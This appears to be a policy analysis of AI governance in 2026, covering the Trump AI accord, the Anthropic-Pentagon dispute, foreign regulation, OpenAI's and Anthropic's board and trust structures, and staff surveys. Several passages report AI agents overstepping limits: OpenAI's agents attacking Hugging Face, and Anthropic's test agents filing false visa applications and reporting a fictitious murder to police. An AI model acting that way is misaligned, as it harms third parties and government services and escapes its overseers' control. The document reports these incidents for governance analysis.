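The draft of the Trump AI accord came from the industry. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about an accord at a state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026). He had been talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson, Stan reports in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia and administration officials helped shape the text before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Officials had good reason to ask companies what was practical, but here a company also wrote the government's initial proposal. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already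 taking some of the steps or had promised to.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties, no standards for auditors, and no federal agency to supervise it. Each company can pick its own auditor, and neither the auditor nor the board committee has to publish anything.

Wang and colleagues concluded from the 2023 commitments that a promise should be precise, fit the company making it and be open to checking. The accord is only partly precise, because it names several dangers but does not specify what level of danger is unacceptable. It also has the auditor check whether the controls are "operating as intended", which lets the company decide what is intended. A company that planned to check one in every thousand of its agents' actions for signs of hacking, and did so, could pass the audit even if that was far too few.

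The accord matches duties to companies better, since monitoring during training is a sensible duty for companies that train frontier models. But Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. The text is also written on behalf of companies that deploy frontier models, a much larger group than those that train them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the deployers will adopt it.

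It is weakest on checking. The public can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but not what the auditor found.

Defenders of the accord mostly argue that it is flexible. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balances regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. National Law Review argues that detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete, and that an outside audit at least means that managers are not the only judges of their own controls. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish companies that break their promises.

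The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company's voluntary public promise may have some legal force. But the commission would need to show that the company broke the promise, which is difficult when the company decides what its controls are meant to do.

Critics doubted that the companies could police themselves at all. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, pointed to the summer's hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risk. Avani Desai, whose firm, Schellman, sells AI assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit the auditors. Her firm could profit from stricter rules on who qualifies as an auditor, but Gujarat's experience suggests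 that she is asking the right question.

### Why the White House asked for so little

The administration had reasons both to reassure voters and to avoid slowing the companies down. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and communities across the country were opposing new data centres. In a September poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But data centre investment was lifting economic growth and the stock market. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology and said the race with China would have no second place.

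Political donations may also have influenced the accord. Greg Brockman, who signed it for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump. Trump had therefore received political support from people who would have to keep the promises he was asking for. This doesn't show that donations influenced the text, and a president who wanted fast growth might have endorsed it without them.

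The administration's approach had also changed since the summer. In June it had set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, and it had held back GPT-5.6. Crowell & Moring describe the September accord as a move in the opposite direction. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if officials were willing to slow one company over a specific national security threat but not to accept a general rule that might slow the whole industry.

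Even as a statement of intent, the 2026 accord is weaker than its predecessor. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called the Biden administration's voluntary commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The 2026 accord says that "over time, it may make sense" to turn its steps into law.

### What has happened since the signing

On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC. At its first official meeting, the task force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study three areas of risk, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026): cybersecurity and critical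 infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Trump had appointed Zuckerberg and Huang, who helped shape the accord, to that council in March, so they may also help assess the risks the accord is supposed to control.

The task force's first action was tougher than the accord. Anthropic had disclosed that its agents had submitted false visa applications to the State Department during testing and had reported a fictitious murder to the Philadelphia police. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports 20 applications between May and August. Officials processed none of them. The task force told all AI developers to report such incidents and repair the harm immediately. Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

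The task force said reporting was "not optional" but did not specify a penalty, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. A few days later, Clayton said the task force was considering a legal requirement to report. He also said a company could not blame an autonomous agent: "If your product does that, you are responsible." Unlike the accord, a reporting law would give officials information that developers had not chosen to share. The administration acted almost three months after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and only after a federal department had been affected.

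On December 3, the companies and the task force agreed on dates for several steps besides hiring auditors and setting minimum standards. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by the end of December each company is to form its internal team and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Each will also "aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. Outsiders can check some of these steps, which is an improvement on the original text. But auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work, and the commitments remain voluntary.

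### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the accord, the government asked a company for very little. In a dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year, the same government had asked for much more, but it wanted fewer restrictions.

In July 2025, Anthropic won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and the military began using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add language allowing "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. The Pentagon said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier could not set limits on lawful military operations.

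On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If he did not, the department might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic comply, or it might declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage. Amodei refused in a public statement two days later. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He also warned that AI could combine data the government can legally buy, such as records of people's movements and web browsing, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He pointed out that the two threats were contradictory because the department would be treating Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

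On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk. That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also protected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

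Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, which would violate the First Amendment, and had probably denied the company a fair process. She also said the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find another supplier.

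A second case concerned a designation the department had made under a different law. On April 8, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. The judges gave more weight to the military's control over its suppliers during an armed conflict than to Anthropic's financial losses. Both decisions were provisional, and neither settled which military uses of AI should be allowed.

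There is a serious argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters choose the president, and Congress funds the armed forces and can restrict what they do, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier set its own conditions, the rules of war would depend partly on which company had the best model that year, and a commander might discover during an operation that the software would not do something the law allowed. Erman and Furendal's argument about authority applies especially strongly here because decisions about war and surveillance are among the most important a state makes. A company with different politics could use the same freedom to impose conditions that Anthropic's supporters would hate.

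Refusing to sell a service is different from deciding for the public. The government was free to buy another model, and it did. Congress could have passed a law on autonomous weapons or on buying data about Americans, and either would have had much more democratic legitimacy than a contract dispute. The Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the department wrote that policy and can change it. The demand for "any lawful use" therefore left much to the discretion of the officials who made it.

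Neither side represented the whole public. Anthropic was defending people who might be watched without a warrant, if the public interest means protecting rights. The government had the stronger claim to decide what the military buys if the public interest means following voters' choices, though this did not entitle it to punish a critic. The people most exposed to autonomous weapons would mainly be foreigners, and neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon answers to them.

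The court distinguished the government's right to choose a supplier from its attempt to ruin one, which neither party could be trusted to do. It could do so only because Anthropic could afford to sue and was willing to lose business. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks with Anthropic, is now another vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. A developer deciding whether to object to a request from the task force may remember what happened in February.

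### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has more binding rules for AI than the United States, but has postponed some of them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery, the new date would be August 2028. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to those dates in May 2026.

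The Commission's official reason was that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. It also wanted to cut costs for European companies, which Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness had described as falling behind partly because of regulation. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

The delay did not cover the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. This fits the theory of incentives fairly well. Europe has few frontier developers, so it gives up little by regulating them, while the postponed rules would have applied to thousands of European businesses that use AI. A government may represent the public better when a rule mainly burdens foreign companies than when it burdens its own.

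The United Kingdom has relied on expert testing rather than binding rules. It set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test frontier models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the government has not passed them. The institute can discover dangers that a developer missed, an advantage over a regulator that has to rely on the company's own tests. However, it depends on developers for access and can't stop a release.

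Britain seems to be holding back from a strict AI law partly to attract American investment, though this is hard to prove. The government has made AI central to its plans for economic growth, and in September 2025 it announced £31 billion of investment by American technology companies alongside a technology agreement with the United States. A strict law would mainly affect American developers, including some of those investors. A country may be lenient to attract foreign developers even if it has no leading developer of its own to protect.

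The Chinese state both restrains and directs developers. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules ban various harmful outputs, but also require content to uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated content. Unlike the White House accord, these rules are mandatory.

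But the Chinese government's main concern has been what chatbots tell people, which is a danger to the Communist Party as well as to the public. The 2023 rules exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the public in China, so they would not cover an internal test like OpenAI's. The government is also pushing companies and public services to adopt AI quickly under its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. Chinese regulators can correct a company far more easily than American regulators can, but Chinese citizens cannot vote out the government that sets the regulators' priorities.

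### What Trump and Xi agreed

National governments have the weakest incentives to address dangers that cross borders, so an agreement between the two leading AI powers could achieve more than either country's domestic rules. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Days later, Trump played down any further cooperation, telling reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

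Trump sounded more willing after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November. He said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, as Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

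By contrast, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its written account of the meeting. That promise was narrower and also could not be enforced, but other countries could at least quote it.

If Bessent described the November agreement correctly, the American government has now accepted a principle close to one of the two limits that Anthropic refused to drop in February, though in a form that no court or legislature can hold it to.

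## Case studies of company control: OpenAI and Anthropic

Governments have asked little of AI developers, so much depends on whether anyone inside a company can overrule its managers. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave that power to people who are supposed to put a public mission ahead of profit. OpenAI's directors used it in November 2023, but their decision was reversed within five days. At Anthropic, nobody has yet used it openly against the managers.

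### Public benefit corporations

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. A public benefit corporation works much the same way, except that its directors must weigh shareholders' returns alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025.

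The public benefit corporation form protects directors who turn down a profit for the public's sake, but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public interest, however badly a decision affects other people. Shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less.

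Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over its externalities, but the general public can't. Both companies therefore have a second body that chooses directors: a nonprofit at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power and give employees a share of the profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to maximise investors' returns. Microsoft invested about $13 billion without getting a seat on the board.

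On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors pressed for his return over the weekend. The board appointed a new interim chief executive instead, and within hours Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Greg Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. About 95% of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats, and only Adam D'Angelo stayed.

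The directors had the legal right to refuse, but OpenAI could not operate without its employees or Microsoft's computing power. The employees held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, and many had been about to sell some of it in a deal that the crisis put at risk. Microsoft's offer made their threat believable because they could keep working together with technology that Microsoft already had a licence to use.

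The offer also left the board with no good way to serve its mission. The employees' letter complained that directors had told executives that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Even if the directors were right in principle, holding out would have moved the same researchers to a publicly traded company not controlled by a nonprofit.

Money may not fully explain the employees' revolt. They knew Altman and the company well, and had seen four directors make a drastic decision without giving detailed reasons. If the directors were wrong, the staff corrected a mistake. But the staff would also have gained from faster growth, so their support for Altman is weak evidence of what people outside OpenAI needed.

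The directors' reasons for firing Altman are still in dispute. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) says safety was reportedly one of them. In its published summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, OpenAI attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. If he did, the board had the authority to correct him but could not rely on the information it needed to decide when to do so.

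Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School compare the episode with one at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, which led to boycotts, lawsuits and pressure from investors. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors had also brought about the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed while the directors and leading researchers who cared most about safety left.

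The comparison shows that a guardian can lose its influence by using it, but Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have had guardians of this kind. It is also unclear how much safety OpenAI lost. Altman would have remained in charge if the directors had done nothing, so the clearest harm from their attempt to remove him was that OpenAI lost people who might have restrained him later.

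### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI next planned to end the nonprofit's control altogether, but this time two elected officials intervened. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of its nonprofits, and that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers. After pressure from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in charge.

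OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, slightly less than Microsoft. Its control comes from special shares rather than from this stake. Under the agreement OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), those shares give the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.

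The agreement also requires more on safety than public benefit corporation law does. In safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

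The arrangement's weak point is that largely the same people run the Foundation and the company. The agreement requires only Kolter and one other Foundation director to stay off the company's board, and it gave OpenAI a year to arrange the second. Gioino reports that Altman selected the current board. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure supports Weissman's conclusion.

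The Foundation's board can also give up its special shares. It must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or weakens the rights attached to those shares. The notice gives the state time to investigate and go to court, but not the power to veto the decision. Fried thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if investors dislike the structure when the company goes public.

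Microsoft's hold over OpenAI has changed too. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide cloud computing, according to Fortune (2025), while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A future board that fell out with Microsoft could get computing power elsewhere, but OpenAI would still have to pay for the services it had agreed to buy.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, sued over its turn towards profit. After three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took about two hours to reject his claims on May 18, 2026. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

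OpenAI won because the jury found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach a charitable trust, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival company should count against him.

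The verdict leaves open whether OpenAI abandoned its mission, but it shows a practical limit of lawsuits as a check. A company can drift from its purpose over many years, and someone who waits until the change is obvious may be too late to sue. Musk also owned a competitor, which made him an awkward representative of the public. The attorneys general had a clearer claim to that role, and they obtained specific conditions before the restructuring went ahead.

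### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI. After Altman's dismissal, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't.

Anthropic had set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust earlier that year. The trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first group after a year-long search, and the trustees now elect their successors to one-year terms. The trust holds a special share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. It was to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

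The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that the trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board on April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That decision is therefore weak evidence of how a board with a trust-appointed majority would treat a similar proposal.

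Anthropic's trustees have less direct power than OpenAI's safety committee. They can advise managers, request an outside review of a risk report and receive notice of certain major decisions. But they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to work through the directors they appoint, or replace those directors.

Trustees can change the trust with the agreement of either the board or the other shareholders. Under what Anthropic calls "failsafe" provisions, a large enough majority of shareholders can also change it without the trustees' consent. A version of the company's charter from before the share sale set that majority at 85% of the voting power, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not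 shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders opposed.

Fried considers this "kill switch" the best feature of the design. He expects trustees to push the company gently and back off when investors strongly object, because they know investors can remove them. That might help the trust avoid the fate of OpenAI's old board. But investors are likely to object most when safety is most expensive, for example when the trust's directors want to hold back a model that would earn billions. Anthropic is less likely to repeat OpenAI's crisis partly because its trustees have more reason to give in early.

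### The founders' 50.1%

Anthropic's share filing of October 26, 2026 changed the balance of power between investors and founders. Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four can decide how it uses the share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Their power does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own, and selling more shares to the public cannot dilute it.

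The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and the founders' majority decides the elections for the other three. The trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from some Nasdaq rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee for nominations and corporate governance.

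The founders' share could also change who controls the kill switch. If the 85% requirement still applies and the founders' 50.1% counts towards it, the other shareholders would have only 49.9% and could not change the trust without the founders. To change it themselves, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the other shareholders' votes. The founders could then stop investors from weakening the trust, but they could also join with enough investors to weaken it.

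### Who could stop an unsafe release

The table compares the people with formal power to stop a company's managers, including its chief executive, from releasing a model that its safety team thinks is unsafe. It also includes Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory inside the listed company Alphabet, which has no separate body to protect a mission.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
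| Who can stop the release? | The Foundation's safety committee or the company's board | A majority of the company's board | Alphabet's chief executive or board |
| Who appoints them? | The Foundation's board | The trust appoints four directors and the founders' votes decide the other three | The board appoints the chief executive, and shareholders elect the board |
| Who can remove them? | The Foundation's board | The trust can remove its four directors, and the founders' votes are decisive for the others | The board can remove the chief executive, and shareholders can remove directors |
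| Who chooses the people with that power? | The Foundation's existing directors | Existing trustees choose new trustees, and the founders chose one another | Nobody chooses Alphabet's shareholders, but its two founders hold most of the votes |
| What must directors consider? | Only the mission, on safety and security | Shareholders' returns, the public purpose and people the company affects | Mainly the interests of the company and its shareholders |

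OpenAI has the stronger formal rules. Its safety committee can halt the model directly, and its directors may not trade safety against profit. At Anthropic, the safety team would need to persuade at least four directors, who could legally give some weight to the money a delay would cost. But Anthropic's oversight is more independent, because its trustees have no financial interest in the company and do not manage it, while most of the OpenAI directors who would have to support the committee also oversee the business.

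DeepMind's safety staff would have to rely on Alphabet's ordinary management. DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but the talks with Google ended in 2021 without one. Alphabet's diversification is an advantage, because it can earn money from search and advertising while it holds back an AI model. Whether it would hold one back depends on its managers and, ultimately, on Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders who control most of its votes.

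Formal power is useful only if the people who hold it learn about the danger. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs that the leaders in charge did not understand. A committee with the power to halt the tests would still have needed someone to explain those signs. Kolter has a right to the information the company's directors receive, but that would not help if the directors had heard nothing either.

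The table also doesn't show who could enforce a decision. Anthropic's employees also own equity. After the share sale, most existing holders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell all their shares, though employees could sell up to 10% from the first day. If the board blocked a valuable model during that time, employees' savings would shrink. They could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did, and many companies would hire them.

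Anthropic's suppliers and investors could add to the pressure. Amazon and Google each owned a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to The Tech Portal. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. But Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the share sale. It could therefore afford to hold back one model for several months, though a pause of several years would be much harder to finance.

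### Does founder control protect a mission?

The argument for founder control is that investors could otherwise vote to abandon the mission. A fund that owns Anthropic shares may want the next model released quickly and can sell before any long-term harm appears. The founders have spent years on AI safety, and seven people with equal votes are less likely to act on one person's whim than a single controlling founder is. Musk, for example, has more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX while owning about 42% of its economic value, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026).

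Founder control also makes it harder for a hostile buyer to take over Anthropic. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so that an outsider cannot replace them all at once.

On the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Eleven days later he announced the six-week training delay. This is some evidence that the founders will accept a cost for safety, although it is unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic. A delay that investors openly opposed would be a better test.

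The founders still have a large financial interest in Anthropic's success. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each holds roughly 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each would keep shares worth about $4 billion. A higher share price would also give them more to donate, so even a founder with no interest in personal wealth could have reason to favour growth.

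Critics of founder control object that shareholders cannot correct founders who turn out to be wrong. *Misalignment Under the Radar* argues that unequal voting rights insulate insiders from accountability, and cites earlier research finding that companies with both such rights and staggered boards gave shareholders poorer returns. But shareholder returns are a weak guide to the public interest. A company that held back dangerous products might earn less but benefit the public by doing so.

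But investors sometimes raise public concerns that managers would prefer to ignore. Shareholder activists raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, but they could not win because Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Shareholder activists at Anthropic would face the same obstacle if the founders neglected a danger.

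Founder control can therefore stop investors, but not the founders themselves, from abandoning the mission. Anthropic needs a strong trust because the founders' good intentions are hard for outsiders to verify and may not last. A business ethics professor worries in *What should I say publicly about accountability* that the founders' power could effectively surpass the trust's after the share sale. Formally, it would not, because the trust's four directors could together outvote the other three and dismiss Dario Amodei. In practice, he and his co-founders would still control most shareholder votes and could ask the staff to take their side.

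## Surveys of staff, experts and the public

People who work on unreleased models can see dangers that outsiders cannot, and Anthropic's staff might not side with the founders against the trust. It would therefore help to know how many staff at frontier developers think their employer is careful enough. No survey of a random sample of these staff appears to be public, so most of the evidence comes from people who chose to speak.

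### Asking staff directly

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, runs an anonymous online survey for anyone at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The core survey takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. The questions cover which concerns staff are aware of, what stops people from raising them, how those concerns are evaluated and where staff can report them. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer.

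Anonymity makes it hard to confirm that respondents work where they claim to. AIWI recruits through channels that give it some idea of who is answering, watches for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and afterwards removes contradictory responses. These checks should catch a prankster, but probably not a former employee or someone answering on a company's behalf. AIWI also promises "no metadata collection" on its website but lists metadata about how people complete the survey among its checks, an inconsistency that a nervous employee might notice.

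AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. The results could show why people stay quiet, but they will be weaker evidence of how common the problem is. AIWI can hardly know how many employees saw the invitation, so it can't calculate a meaningful response rate. It also campaigns against preemption, which may discourage staff who disagree from responding.

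In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent about safety, according to a study by the Movchan Agency. The survey question was broader than that, covering any safety, capability or accuracy concern that someone had kept to themselves in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. An engineer who once let an exaggerated product claim pass would count, as would one who hid a serious danger. Of the respondents, 54% had stayed silent more than once, which leaves 28% who had done so once.

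The result also depends on who the "AI workers" were and how the agency found them. The term could cover a researcher at OpenAI or someone who adds a chatbot to a shopping website. People with a grievance are also often keener to answer. Suppose 480 of 1,000 workers had stayed silent, and half of them took the survey but only a tenth of the other 520 did. Silent workers would then make up 240 of the 292 respondents, or 82%, although they were only 48% of all the workers. Mousicos also reports that 72% of respondents would support a pause in AI capabilities. AI workers in general may be that worried, or worried ones may have been more likely to respond.

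Of those asked why they had kept quiet, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity. Both fears are plausible at frontier developers, where few employers compete for the same specialists and shares can make up much of a person's wealth.

Journalists have interviewed smaller groups of staff at frontier AI companies. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) drew on interviews with a dozen employees at several companies, shortly after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned. Nine described meetings among staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind after the Hugging Face incident, and six said some workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap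 between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

In 2024, employees of the consultancy Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a report commissioned by the US State Department. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, one lab employee described a lax approach to safety at their lab, and another worried that theirs could not contain a highly capable AI. Many feared that they would lose their influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly.

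These interviews show that serious concern exists at several companies and predates the summer's incidents. They can't establish whether the concern has spread, because a reporter looking for worried employees at a company of several thousand will usually find a dozen.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

The largest public statement of staff opinion so far is *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition published on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They say no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

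The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter don't ask anyone to slow down yet. A government could fully meet their request by funding research into how countries might verify a limit on AI training, without imposing one. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this restraint helped the letter attract people who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

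The signers include Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), contains 1,134 signatures from the first day. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signers (267) withheld their names from the public. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was absent.

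The signers' comments show how little they had to agree on:

- Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous, but wants the option to slow down.
- Danny Sawyer of Google fears that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.
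- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead, so any slowdown would have to bind its competitors too.
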